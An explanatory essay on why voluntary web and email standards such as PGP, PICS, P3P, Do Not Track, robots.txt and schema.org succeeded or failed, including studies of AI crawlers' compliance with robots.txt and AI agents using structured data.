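Clark and colleagues describe several experimental systems in which a trusted server finds and supplies keys automatically. People in laboratory tests used these systems successfully and liked them, but nearly 20 years of such research had made little impact on the software available to the public. Because most people never got the chance to use the better designs, this history doesn't show whether poor usability alone kept them from encrypting their email. But it does raise the question of why nobody with a large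 email service wanted to offer those designs.

Clark and colleagues found that S/MIME products such as IBM's Notes had been reasonably usable since the 1990s, and that companies and government departments had adopted S/MIME on a large scale. An organisation's IT department can give everyone keys on the same day, so nobody has to wait for colleagues to adopt encryption. PGP has also worked for small groups of journalists and activists. Encryption seems to spread where a group is small enough to agree or has someone in charge, which is broadly consistent with Olson's argument about small groups. But companies also had more demand for encryption, because they had trade secrets to protect and regulations to obey, so easier coordination may not fully explain why they adopted it.

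Demand among the general public looks weak. Surveys and interviews that Clark and colleagues reviewed found people who weren't worried about their email, saw no need to protect it, or doubted that any system could. Even in one activist organisation, many members thought that encrypting routine messages was paranoid. Clark and colleagues suspected that usability might not be the main obstacle. Yet Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues (2021) found in *Secure Email* that more than 60% of email users didn't know that such encryption existed. Those users hadn't rejected it, and people are less likely to hear of a tool that none of their friends use, so some of what surveys record as low demand is probably a result of low adoption.

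Email providers had their own reasons not to offer end-to-end encryption. They scan incoming messages for spam and malicious software and let users search years of old mail, and both are much harder if the provider can't read the messages. Clark and colleagues argue that users would notice losing search or spam filtering sooner than losing privacy, which usually happens without any visible sign. When Google added S/MIME for organisations in 2017, its servers held the private keys, so Google could still read and filter the mail. In the blog post *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt*, the security practitioner bfswa (2025) notes that most webmail still has no built-in PGP, with the Swiss service Proton a notable exception.

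Providers' incentives explain the last twenty years better than the first ten. Whitten and Tygar's participants used PGP through a plug-in for Eudora, an email program that ran on their own computer, so they needed no provider's permission. PGP was already doing badly with novices then. The incentives better explain why no large provider rescued PGP, though one could have.

Two other obstacles mattered less, or at least didn't last. The US government investigated Zimmermann for breaking arms export law and restricted the export of strong encryption. Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. The government dropped the investigation in 1996 and the restrictions collapsed in 2000, but no wave of adoption followed. The split between PGP and S/MIME lasted longer. Privacy advocates preferred PGP, large organisations preferred S/MIME, and the two standards were incompatible. Clark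 and colleagues describe software vendors and buyers who avoided choosing the wrong standard by staying with unencrypted email. This closely resembles the excess inertia that economists modelled in 1985.

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they affect different parts of the decision to adopt. In terms of the worked example, poor usability raises the cost, *c*, and providers who won't build in encryption keep it high. Weak demand lowers *b*, the value of other people's adoption. A shortage of partners keeps *s*, the share who have adopted, near zero. *a* is also close to zero. Because all four discourage adoption, no single study can show how much each one contributed.

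The university data give some idea of what would have happened if many more people had had keys. Between two people who both have keys, *s* is effectively 1, and encryption still seems not to have been worth the trouble for about 97% of messages. If these correspondents were at all typical, PGP may not have had a critical mass to reach, because giving everyone a key would have left most email unencrypted with the software and demand that existed. A system that encrypted automatically might have done much better, because it would have cut *c* to almost nothing and worked even for people who didn't care about encryption.

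### Nothing broke it, and its replacements came late

PGP failed mainly because few people adopted it. Novices were struggling with it in 1999, eight years after its release, even though technical progress over those years had mostly made it easier to use. If technology had stopped advancing in June 1991, PGP users would have had just as few people to exchange encrypted email with, demand would have been just as weak, and the interface would have been even harder to use.

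There is a modest case that other services have replaced PGP. As bfswa points out, organisations now do much of their internal writing on Slack and Teams, and people who want privacy can use messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, which encrypt automatically. Some people who might once have learned PGP no longer have a reason to. But these services became popular long after PGP had stalled, so they better explain why it didn't recover than why it failed. Slack and Teams also don't provide the same privacy as PGP, since the companies that run them can read the messages.

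The evidence for circumvention is even weaker, because no advance in code-breaking defeated PGP. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods that most PGP and S/MIME keys use today, and an eavesdropper could record encrypted email now to decrypt later. This threatens the few messages that people did encrypt, but it can't have discouraged anyone in the 1990s from encrypting the rest.

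Preparing for that danger has brought back an old problem, because a user who switches to safer keys today can't be sure that the recipient has compatible software. In Whitten and Tygar's test, one of the five colleagues had an older type of key than the others. Three participants sent a message that this colleague couldn't open, and only one of them solved the problem. In *They Will See Johnny's Message*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of email software and device with keys designed to resist quantum computers. None could generate such a key without outside tools. Of the 24 that supported PGP's message format, ten rejected all 19 test keys. Only three of the keys worked in both of the main families of software that accepted any.

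## Labels and requests that websites and browsers were asked to honour, 1994 to the present

Labels on websites need more parties to cooperate than encrypted email, which needs only a sender and a recipient. The site's owner has to describe the site honestly, a browser maker has to build software that reads the description, and a user has to turn that software on. Two schemes since the 1990s have worked this way, and two others have relied on requests from users or site owners that others could respect or ignore. All four are the closest precedents for labels on AI output, because nothing technical stopped anyone from lying or from ignoring the request.

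### Websites that rated themselves for parents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards, designed the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) as an alternative to government censorship. PICS was a format for ratings that software could read, and other organisations supplied the rating systems. An American body that had started out rating video games created RSACi, the system that came with Internet Explorer. A site's owner scored pages from 0 to 4 for violence, nudity, sex and language. Calling a police officer a "pig" earned a 3 for language, according to the journalism magazine AJR. Parents chose the highest score that the browser would allow.

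Browser makers quickly added support for the ratings. In MIT News' *Personal rating system available on Web*, a member of the PICS steering committee said in March 1996 that the scheme had gone from design to market in eight months. Internet Explorer could read the ratings from version 3 onward and Netscape from version 4.5, so many parents already had the software. But few websites were rated. MSNBC tried rating its own news pages from late 1996 and, AJR reported, found the work cumbersome because editors had to review and score each story.

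RSACi's successor, the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), took over in 1999 with support from the European Commission and much of the online industry. It replaced the scores with yes-or-no statements, such as whether a site contained gambling. Five years later, ICRA (2004) acknowledged to a W3C workshop that few websites had adopted labels, and that even some well-known sites had labelled only some of their pages.

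Nobody knows exactly how many sites took part. In a mailing list post, Clow (1997) quoted a press release claiming that RSACi had labelled more than 35,000 sites in 12 months. Phil Archer, who worked on ICRA's technology for more than eight years, guessed in *Experiences from the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA)* (2010) that there were never more than about 10,000 labelled sites. The two figures may be counts of different things. In *ICRAfail* (2009), Archer recalls that only a fraction of the people who generated a label ever put it on their site, and that many of those soon took it off. ICRA's staff used to mention the 100,000 sites in their database, which was true but misleading.

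Unlabelled sites were the main difficulty. A filter that relied on labels had to treat them all alike, so a parent had to choose between blocking nearly the whole web and allowing nearly all of it. ICRA therefore aimed to label the 100 most popular sites, which would have covered much of what people read, but it fell far short. Most of its own member companies never labelled their sites, although the matter came up at almost every board meeting Archer attended.

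One of ICRA's recruitment drives worked for a while. For $100 a year, small companies could become associate members if they labelled their sites, and in return ICRA's website linked to theirs. The link was a selective incentive in Olson's sense. Google ranked sites partly by who linked to them, so the link was worth far more than the fee, and about 400 members joined. When ICRA put a warning page in front of the list of links, the links lost their value, and most of the members left and removed their labels.

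A much cruder label did better. The American adult industry, which wanted to prevent compulsory labelling, devised a tag meaning "restricted to adults" that was identical on every page. Archer considered it technically naive but rather successful, since many adult sites adopted it and filter makers recognised it. Unlabelled sites were also less of a problem, because a filter could block every page with the tag and leave the rest of the web alone. Each additional adult site that used the tag therefore made the filter a little more useful.

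ICRA stopped operating its labels in late 2008. W3C no longer maintains its page *Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS)*, which refers developers to POWDER, a newer format that few people use for child protection.

#### Did better filters replace the labels?

Filters that need no help from websites took over. In a reply to a web developer, Archer (2011) advised against adding labels for child protection because the filters people used worked well without them. Archer explains in *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail* that these filters combine lists of domain names with automatic analysis of each page.

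Archer's 2010 slides give a reason to expect labels to give way to better filters whenever adoption is incomplete. A filter needs some way to judge sites that have no label. Once it can do that reliably, it can judge labelled sites the same way, and the labels add little.

But the order of events doesn't fit substitution very well. Editors were already finding the ratings burdensome in 1996, and take-up was still poor in 2004. Filtering products existed by 1996, when their makers were among the companies planning to support PICS, so some site owners may have expected labels to become unnecessary. But Archer doesn't report anyone giving that reason. Site owners asked why they should bother when so few others had, and the large filtering companies ignored labels because there were too few to be useful. Labels had already failed to win wide adoption when better classification removed any reason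 to try again. *ICRAfail* discloses that by 2009 Archer worked for a company that sold automated content analysis, so Archer's view of automated classification deserves some caution.

Better filters also fell short of what PICS was meant to do. Archer thought only a handful of parents would set up a label-based filter even if every site had a label. *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2026) records that participants still complained that few families used parental controls. Governments have increasingly required websites to check visitors' ages instead, which doesn't depend on parents setting anything up.

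### Privacy policies for browsers to read

P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, applied a similar idea to privacy. Under this 2002 W3C standard, a website could publish a file stating what data it collected, why, who received it and how long the site kept it. The site could also send a *compact policy* with each cookie, using short codes such as FIN for financial information and TEL for telemarketing. A cookie is a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser. The browser could compare the codes with the user's preferences and reject the cookie if they clashed.

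P3P spread further than PICS. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) found P3P policies on 10% of the sites in the top 20 results for about 20,000 typical searches, and on 21% for shopping searches.

Internet Explorer 6 gave websites a strong reason to send compact policies. By default, it rejected *third-party* cookies that arrived without a compact policy. These cookies come from a company other than the site the person is visiting, and advertisers rely on them. In the worked example's terms, one decision by Microsoft raised *a*, the benefit of adopting alone, for thousands of companies.

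The browser rewarded websites for sending codes, whether or not the codes were true. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote software to look for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions. They found errors at 11,176 of the sites, or about 34%. Of the 100 most visited websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. Amazon's policy consisted entirely of the meaningless code AMZN, and Facebook's had consisted entirely of HONK in 2009.

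Internet Explorer accepted HONK because it only looked for combinations of codes that described objectionable practices. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and never checked that the required ones were present. It blocked third-party cookies from companies that sent nothing or admitted to bad practices, but allowed them from companies that sent nonsense. Under the default settings, it allowed the cookies that came with 98% of the invalid policies.

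Microsoft helped to spread the false markings. Its support website recommended an invalid policy, CAO PSA OUR, to developers whose cookies the browser was blocking by mistake, and Leon and colleagues found that string 2,756 times. A blogger on the publisher O'Reilly's website offered another string, promising that it would get cookies past any privacy setting. It appeared 4,360 times and contained no error that software could detect. The researchers examined 30 of the sites using it and found ordinary written privacy policies at 15, none of which matched the codes.

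The 34% figure therefore probably underestimates the share of compact policies that were false. But it overstates how many separate companies made errors, because large hosts repeated the same mistake across many sites. Counting each domain only once lowers the figure to 24%. Some errors were plainly typing mistakes. The sample came mostly from sites already known to have compact policies, so it shows how accurate the policies were but not how common they were.

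P3P failed because websites adopted its format without honestly describing their privacy practices, not because technology advanced. A website could already have entered a meaningless policy such as "HONK" in 2002. This is closer to non-adoption than to circumvention, even though a count of compact policies would have made the scheme look healthy. A platform that hid unlabelled AI pictures but never checked the labels it received would create the same incentive to supply labels without making them accurate.

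Punishing false statements might have helped. Leon and colleagues thought that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a false P3P compact policy as deceptive, but it had not brought any such case. W3C had already stopped work on P3P in 2007. In Out-Law News' *Privacy policy tool failed because of browser rejection, says W3C lawyer*, W3C's lawyer blamed browser companies for not supporting it. That explanation is incomplete, since many websites adopted P3P only because Microsoft supported it, and Microsoft's browser read the codes so carelessly that many of those websites could send meaningless ones.

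### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track avoided the problem of dishonest websites by having the user make the statement. A person ticked a box in the browser, which added the signal "DNT: 1" to every page request. Websites and advertising companies were meant to stop tracking that person from site to site.

The signal spread quickly because only a few companies had to add it, at very little cost. The FTC endorsed the idea in December 2010, Firefox added the setting in 2011, and the other major browsers had it by the end of 2012. Compliance required thousands of websites and advertising companies to give up income from targeted advertising while their competitors kept it. Most of the benefit went to users, who weren't paying. For such a company, *a* is below zero, and it doesn't rise when other companies comply.

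Supporters and advertisers also couldn't agree on what the signal meant. A W3C working group spent years arguing over whether a website that received it could still collect data to count visitors or prevent fraud. Then, in 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers had said they would respect a choice that users made themselves, and they argued that a default didn't count. Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from that browser. A gatekeeper's default had again caused problems, this time by giving companies that didn't want to comply a respectable excuse.

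A few large websites honoured Do Not Track requests, including Twitter, which stopped in 2017. W3C closed the standard's working group in January 2019, noting that too few companies had implemented it. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because websites could use it to help recognise a particular browser. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

By then, browser makers had begun to protect users without relying on websites to cooperate. Safari started restricting cross-site tracking in 2017 and blocked all third-party cookies by default from 2020, and Firefox began blocking known trackers by default in 2019. A single browser maker could do this for all its users. This blocking can't explain why Do Not Track failed, because websites had already been ignoring it for years. Blocking is also only a partial substitute, because trackers can identify many devices from details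 such as their fonts and screen size, and Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is almost the same technology as Do Not Track. A browser sends a short signal telling websites not to sell or share the user's personal data. The main difference is that California requires the businesses its privacy law covers to treat the signal as a valid legal request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. Colorado has required businesses to respect it since July 2024, and from January 2027 California will require browser makers to offer a signal of this kind.

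The comparison is close to an experiment on the effect of legal backing, because the technology barely changed. But Global Privacy Control also makes a narrower request, which refers to rights already defined in law, so companies have less room to argue over its meaning. A settlement shows that a state is willing to enforce the rule, but not how many websites obey it. People outside the states with such laws still depend largely on companies' goodwill.

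### Crawlers and robots.txt

Search engines discover web pages using crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically. Since 1994, site owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list the pages they want crawlers to avoid. They can write rules for all crawlers or for particular ones by name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards, formally adopted the format in 2022, but the standard didn't make the rules binding on crawlers.

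Search engines mostly complied for decades, and they had good reasons to. Reading one small file takes a crawler almost no resources, and the rules often help it avoid wasting time on duplicate or endless pages. Search engines also needed site owners' goodwill. Owners let them copy pages because people then clicked through from the search results, and an owner who felt cheated could block a crawler that identified itself. One website and one search engine could both benefit from the file even if nobody else used it, so it easily met Thaler and Aboba's test that early adopters should benefit.

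Generative AI has weakened this exchange of access for visitors. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary search result in 15% of visits when Google showed no AI summary and in 8% when it did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of the visits that had one. Pew didn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Still, site owners have less reason to welcome crawlers if they get fewer visitors in return, and AI companies that send few visitors have less goodwill to lose.

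Website owners responded by tightening their rules. According to *terms.txt*, the share of text that AI crawlers were restricted from using, among the most actively maintained sites in widely used training datasets, rose from almost none in April 2023 to more than a quarter in April 2024. But an owner who wants to exclude only AI crawlers has to know their names. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample had only rules that applied to all crawlers.

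#### Do AI crawlers comply?

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes an early, small test in which seven AI crawlers visited the researchers' site. Six came from companies that had promised to obey robots.txt, and all six did. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, didn't obey.

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on a busy website at their own university. They changed its robots.txt file every two weeks, from almost no restrictions to a request that crawlers wait 30 seconds between pages, then a ban on most of the site, and finally a ban on all of it. Average compliance fell from 62% for the delay request to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban.

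Part of that fall comes from how they measured compliance. A crawler that made only one visit automatically passed the 30-second test, and many crawlers had been waiting that long before anyone asked them to. The averages also include many obscure programs that have nothing to do with AI. The results for well-known AI crawlers varied far more:

| Crawler | Company | Had promised to obey | Requests that obeyed the partial ban | Requests that obeyed the full ban |
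|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Under the full ban, an operator's promise to obey was a fairly good guide to whether its crawler did, with Applebot the clear exception. Applebot may have been following Apple's published policy, which is to obey the rules for Google's crawler when a file names Google's but not Apple's. The university's file exempted Google's crawler from the bans. OpenAI's poor results under the partial ban are harder to explain, though slowness in re-reading the file may have contributed. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently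 re-read robots.txt within a week. They also found signs that some disobedient visitors had falsely labelled themselves with a respectable crawler's name.

The experiment can't show whether the biggest search engines still comply, because Google, Bing and six other crawlers were exempted at the university's request.

More recent tests concern programs that fetch a page when someone asks an AI assistant a question. This traffic grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The robots.txt standard covers crawlers but doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers, so each company can decide whether the rules apply.

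Companies have made different decisions about whether their AI services check robots.txt before fetching a page. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services about pages on two websites they ran and recorded every visit. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and neither did any visitor the researchers could trace to xAI. The researchers could confirm that the file was read before a page was fetched for only one of ten consumer apps.

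The test websites allowed every visitor to see everything, so no fetcher broke a rule. But a fetcher that doesn't read the rules can obey them only by chance, unless another of the company's programs passes them on. ChatGPT-User's behaviour seems to have changed. In early 2025 OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT-User would comply, and under the university's full ban it had requested only robots.txt. OpenAI now states in its documentation that the rules may not apply, because a person starts each fetch.

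Site owners would find it especially hard to restrict xAI. Its fetcher identified itself as an ordinary web browser, so they can't name it in robots.txt. It made 8,286 requests from 7,774 different addresses, so they can't easily block it by address.

Of the four schemes, robots.txt best supports the claim, although crawlers never needed new technology to ignore the file. Better AI made other people's pages more valuable to copy and sent fewer visitors back in exchange, so a request that had suited both sides for nearly thirty years began to suit only one. AI also created a type of visitor that the rules didn't clearly cover. Even so, some of the largest AI companies continue to comply, which suggests that better technology doesn't always defeat a voluntary request.

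#### Blocking and successor standards

Some website owners no longer rely on requests. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network that delivers pages for many websites now blocks AI agents by default on new customers' pages that carry advertising. The block doesn't need AI companies' cooperation, but it works only if the network recognises their agents. Researchers can often tell agents from people by their behaviour, but the puzzles websites use to keep programs out no longer reliably stop agents.

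Others are trying to improve the request. In 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to agree on standard terms for site owners to state how AI systems may use their pages. *terms.txt* proposes a way for owners to set conditions, including payment, and argues that robots.txt can't serve as a licence. Clearer terms would remove the excuse that a rule is ambiguous, but a company could still ignore them.

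IETF participants have also proposed that AI agents sign their requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify which company sent each one. Chen and colleagues argue that any enforceable control has to start with this kind of verification. Signatures would expose impostors that use a well-behaved crawler's name. They would do less about a fetcher that poses as a person's browser, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, and a website that blocked all unsigned requests would block its human readers too.

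## The Semantic Web and the machines that learned to read without it, 1999 to 2026

The website ratings of the 1990s relied on owners to describe a few features of their pages, such as how violent they were. The Semantic Web was a much more ambitious plan, in which owners would describe everything on a page that a computer program might need to know. Search engines could already find pages containing the word "cook", but couldn't distinguish pages about a chef, a recipe or somebody named Cook. By 1999 W3C had a first standard for writing such descriptions. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), co-written by Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web in 1989, then explained to readers of *Scientific American* what the standard was for.

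In their story, a woman called Lucy learns that her mother needs physical therapy and asks her *agent*, a program that acts on her behalf, to arrange it. The agent looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers, then matches their free appointments with Lucy's diary and her brother's. Neither Lucy nor her brother has to phone a clinic or fill in a form.

### What the clinic had to publish

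A clinic's web page might tell human visitors which days Dr. Hartman works there. Under the plan, the page would also carry hidden statements for programs, each with a subject, a verb and an object. For the imaginary Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic, they might have looked like this:

| Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hartman | works at | Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic |
| Dr. Hartman | works on | Mondays |
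| Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic | has zip code | 14850 |

W3C's standard for such statements is RDF, the Resource Description Framework, and a single statement is called a *triple*. Many people are named Hartman, so RDF identifies people, places and even verbs by unique codes that look like web addresses. The codes also separate different meanings of one word, such as "address". In an example from Berners-Lee and colleagues, a business sends clowns to deliver balloons to its customers, but the addresses it has are billing addresses. Many of them are post office boxes, so the clowns end up at post offices.

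Websites would also use different words for the same thing. If the clinic wrote "zip code" and the insurer wrote "postal code", an agent would have no basis for comparing the two. The remedy was an *ontology*, a shared file that defines terms and the relations between them. It can list the two terms as equivalent, and it can contain rules for drawing conclusions. Given that Cornell University is in Ithaca and that Ithaca is in New York State, a program can work out which state to put on a letter to Cornell.

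Berners-Lee and colleagues presented the plan as an alternative to better AI. They wrote that an agent could use the clinic's page without artificial intelligence on the scale of HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In their story, the clinic's office manager, who had never studied computer science, added the meaning to the page with off-the-shelf software and a vocabulary from the Physical Therapy Association.

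Somebody at the clinic would have had to choose the terms, enter the statements and correct them whenever Dr. Hartman changed days. Lucy and her mother would have gained most. The clinic would have gained a patient, but only once patients had agents and insurers published compatible data, and neither was the case in 2001. In the threshold formula, *a* was close to zero and *c* was substantial. *Revitalizing the Semantic Web* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same point and describes the markup as unpaid work for a reader that did not yet exist.

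### Why critics expected the plan to fail

The writer Cory Doctorow published a rebuttal, *Metacrap* (2001), three months after the *Scientific American* article. It listed seven obstacles to a world of reliable *metadata*, or data about data, and almost all of them concerned people. Sellers lie if lying attracts customers. People are also careless, even when it loses them money. A search on eBay for "plam" found nine listings for "Plam Pilots", although misspelt listings attract fewer bids. Competitors won't agree on a vocabulary, because a maker of economical washing machines wants energy use at the top of the list and a maker of flashy ones wants colour.

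Those objections would have applied whether or not AI improved. But Doctorow also described a method that Google could use alone, which was to judge a page's importance by counting the links to it. People make links for their own reasons, so Google could collect millions of opinions without asking anybody to fill in a description. Counting links replaced metadata as a way to pick out the pages worth reading, but it couldn't tell Lucy when Dr. Hartman was in.

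Eight years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, set out a more general alternative in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They agreed that people were part of the problem. Small websites lacked the skills, and in some fields the leading firms opposed any shared ontology because it would help their competitors. Cost was another obstacle, since one project had spent $10,000 a page turning a chemistry textbook into formal statements. At that rate, the web's trillion pages would have cost ten quadrillion dollars.

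Halevy and colleagues recommended learning from what people had already written. They argued that machine translation had improved quickly because people translate documents every day for their own purposes, which leaves huge numbers of examples. Tables on the web offered something similar, and researchers had collected 2.5 million different sets of column headings from 150 million of them. If "Company" and "Company Name" almost never appear in the same table, but each appears beside the same other headings, they probably mean the same thing. This is the zip code problem again, and a program can tackle it without an ontology.

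They wrote that getting two booking systems to exchange exact dates and prices is a different problem from interpreting human language, and they didn't claim that reading text would do everything the Semantic Web was meant to do. But they also pointed out that markup leaves much of the interpretation undone. A label can mark "Joe's Pizza" as a company name without showing which of several hundred Joe's Pizzas is meant.

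Their methods were still far from able to read the clinic's page and book an appointment. The plan had stalled by then. When the Web Data Commons project first surveyed the web in 2010, it found *structured data*, a general term for machine-readable statements in a page, on 5.7% of pages. Much of it was simpler than what Berners-Lee and colleagues had proposed.

### What search engines offered in return

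Markup spread once a few large companies began to reward it. Yahoo and then Google started adding details from marked-up pages to their search results for recipes, events and a few other subjects. *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, by Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, reports that a few hundred thousand websites soon took part. But the search engines recommended different vocabularies. Most site owners were confused and added no markup, and those who did add it often got it wrong.

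In 2011 Bing, Google and Yahoo launched schema.org, a single vocabulary for describing things such as people, places, products and events. The Russian search engine Yandex joined later. A site that used schema.org could get a "rich snippet", a search result with a picture, a price or a star rating, which tends to attract more clicks. A restaurant could benefit even if no other restaurant used schema.org. The search engines had raised *a*, as Microsoft did for the privacy-policy format P3P.

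They also reduced the work. The original plan needed an agreed code for every person, town and song. Schema.org needed codes only for a few thousand general terms, such as "musician" and "date of birth", and left the search engines to work out which musician a page referred to. Guha and two colleagues concluded that when many parties publish and few read, the readers should do the difficult work. By 2015, 31.3% of the pages in their sample of 10 billion had schema.org markup, up from 22% a year earlier. All three worked for Google or Microsoft, which sponsored schema.org, but outside counts also show rapid growth.

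Web Data Commons found structured data on 51% of pages and 44% of websites in a public crawl from October 2024 (Brinkmann 2025). The number of sites using it to describe a local business, such as a clinic, had risen from 231,000 in 2017 to 1.5 million. The 2024 crawl covered fewer pages than the 2017 one, so a larger crawl doesn't explain the increase. Growth in the overall share has slowed, however, since 47.4% of pages already had structured data in October 2021 (Primpeli 2022).

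The table comes from *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of structured data formats* (2026) by W3Techs, a survey company that counts websites by format. Its figures are higher because it surveys different sites and includes more formats. JSON-LD and Microdata are two ways of writing schema.org statements into a page.

| Share of websites using | January 2018 | January 2022 | January 2024 | April 2026 |
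|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Graph | 36.0% | 60.1% | 65.5% | 70.6% |
| JSON-LD | 18.1% | 41.3% | 46.5% | 53.4% |
| Microdata | 13.1% | 21.5% | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| Dublin Core | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| No format in the survey | 55.1% | 30.3% | 25.1% | 21.3% |

Use of markup did not fall after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as it might have if language models had made markup pointless. JSON-LD's share rose by 6.8 percentage points during 2021, by 3 during 2022, and by two or three a year since, so most of the slowdown came before chatbots were popular. Microdata has declined slightly, but Google recommends JSON-LD, and sites that switch to it are still adding markup. These figures are weaker evidence of demand than they look, though, because software that adds markup automatically will keep adding it whether or not anyone still uses it.

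Schema.org is also only a small part of what its predecessors were meant to achieve. Hogan's *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On* reports a 2019 survey of 113 people, mostly specialists in the field. When asked how far the 2001 vision had come true, 60 of the 112 who answered chose one of the two lowest points on a five-point scale, and nobody chose the highest. Yet respondents named schema.org most often as a success.

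#### Open Graph and Dublin Core

Some markup formats spread much further than others. On 24 February 2026, 70.1% of websites used Open Graph and 0.8% used Dublin Core, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of structured data formats for websites* (2026). Dublin Core, the older format, supplies standard terms for facts such as a document's date and publisher, roughly like a library catalogue card. Open Graph has let site owners control how their pages appear on Facebook since April 2010, according to Peeters's *Types of Structured Data on the Web* (2026).

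A basic description in either format takes a few lines of code, so effort alone can't explain a gap of nearly ninety to one. The formats differ much more in how much they benefit the publisher. A newspaper that adds Open Graph gets a proper headline and picture whenever a reader shares one of its articles, even if no other newspaper uses the format. Adding Dublin Core makes the articles easier to catalogue, which mainly helps whoever runs the catalogue. No search engine or social network of Facebook's size has offered publishers a comparable reward for using it.

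Site-building software widened the gap. Guha and colleagues considered extensions for WordPress and Drupal, two popular programs for running websites, a key reason for schema.org's spread. An extension writes the markup from information the owner has already entered. This reduces *c* to almost zero and makes a few software makers gatekeepers for millions of sites. It's hard to say how much of the growth came from automation and how much from private benefit, because software makers tend to automate what their customers already want.

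A newer format, llms.txt, gives some idea of what automation does when the reward is doubtful. The proposed file offers language models a simplified text version of a website. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) found it on about 2% of sites. Google has often said that it doesn't use the file, although Anthropic has supported the format. One extension, All in One SEO, had generated 39.6% of the files, so many site owners may not know that they have one.

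A low figure is unsurprising for something so new, and Open Graph has had 15 years to spread. But llms.txt also has a problem that Open Graph never had, because language models can already read the ordinary page. The simplified copy may save some computing without providing new information.

### Getting facts from pages without markup

Programs were extracting facts from ordinary web pages long before language models existed. They usually learned the layout of one website and stopped working when its owner redesigned it. Pinterest used this method successfully but struggled to extend it beyond 10,000 websites, because people had to keep labelling new examples to repair the programs.

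*Cross-Domain Web Information Extraction at Pinterest* (Farag, Halina and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's replacement. The system loads a page as a browser would and records where each piece of text or picture appears and what it looks like. Small machine-learning models then pick out the title, price and main picture. They can learn, for example, that a crossed-out price next to another one is usually the old price, and apply this to websites that were not in their training examples. Pinterest's labelling team supplied tens of thousands of these examples, with no work from the websites' owners.

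The system handles more than 1,000 pages a second. It was more accurate than the language models Pinterest tried, which included GPT-4o mini and o1, and about a thousand times cheaper than the cheapest GPT model. Those language models are now well out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the system is relative to the models of late 2026. It does show that a company could do without markup before large language models were cheap enough for the job.

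Pinterest is the best example of substitution in this history because it had earlier relied on markup. In 2015 Guha and colleagues listed it among the companies using schema.org, which supplied details for recipes, films and products. Ten years later Farag and colleagues reported that schema.org and Open Graph data was often missing or contradicted what visitors saw on the page. Visitors don't see this markup, so errors can go unnoticed for years, as they did in P3P's privacy codes. Pinterest had reason to build its own extractor, both because the markup had never become complete or accurate enough and because the technology for extraction had become good enough.

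#### An experiment with four shops

Pinterest needed only a handful of facts from each page. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, tested something closer to Lucy's errand. They built four simulated online shops with 4,421 products between them and gave AI agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest suitable graphics card or completing a purchase. Agents running on four different language models tried the tasks in four ways:

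| How the agent got its information | Accuracy (F1) | Tasks completed exactly | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking through ordinary pages | 0.67 | 57% | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Searching plain text from those pages | 0.77 | 68% | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| Querying each shop's own data format | 0.75 | 62% | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| Querying all shops in schema.org's format | 0.76 | 64% | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

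F1 combines the share of the agent's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. A perfect score is 1.

The second row shows that agents can do without structured data, despite the gap between the first and last rows. In that test, a search engine had collected the shops' pages and stripped out the markup and menus, and the agents did as well with the remaining text as with schema.org data. Clicking through pages was slow and error-prone mainly because of the clicking itself, rather than the lack of structured data. When the agents ran on GPT-5 and had to find a clearly specified product, they scored 0.96 with plain text, the shops' own formats and schema.org alike.

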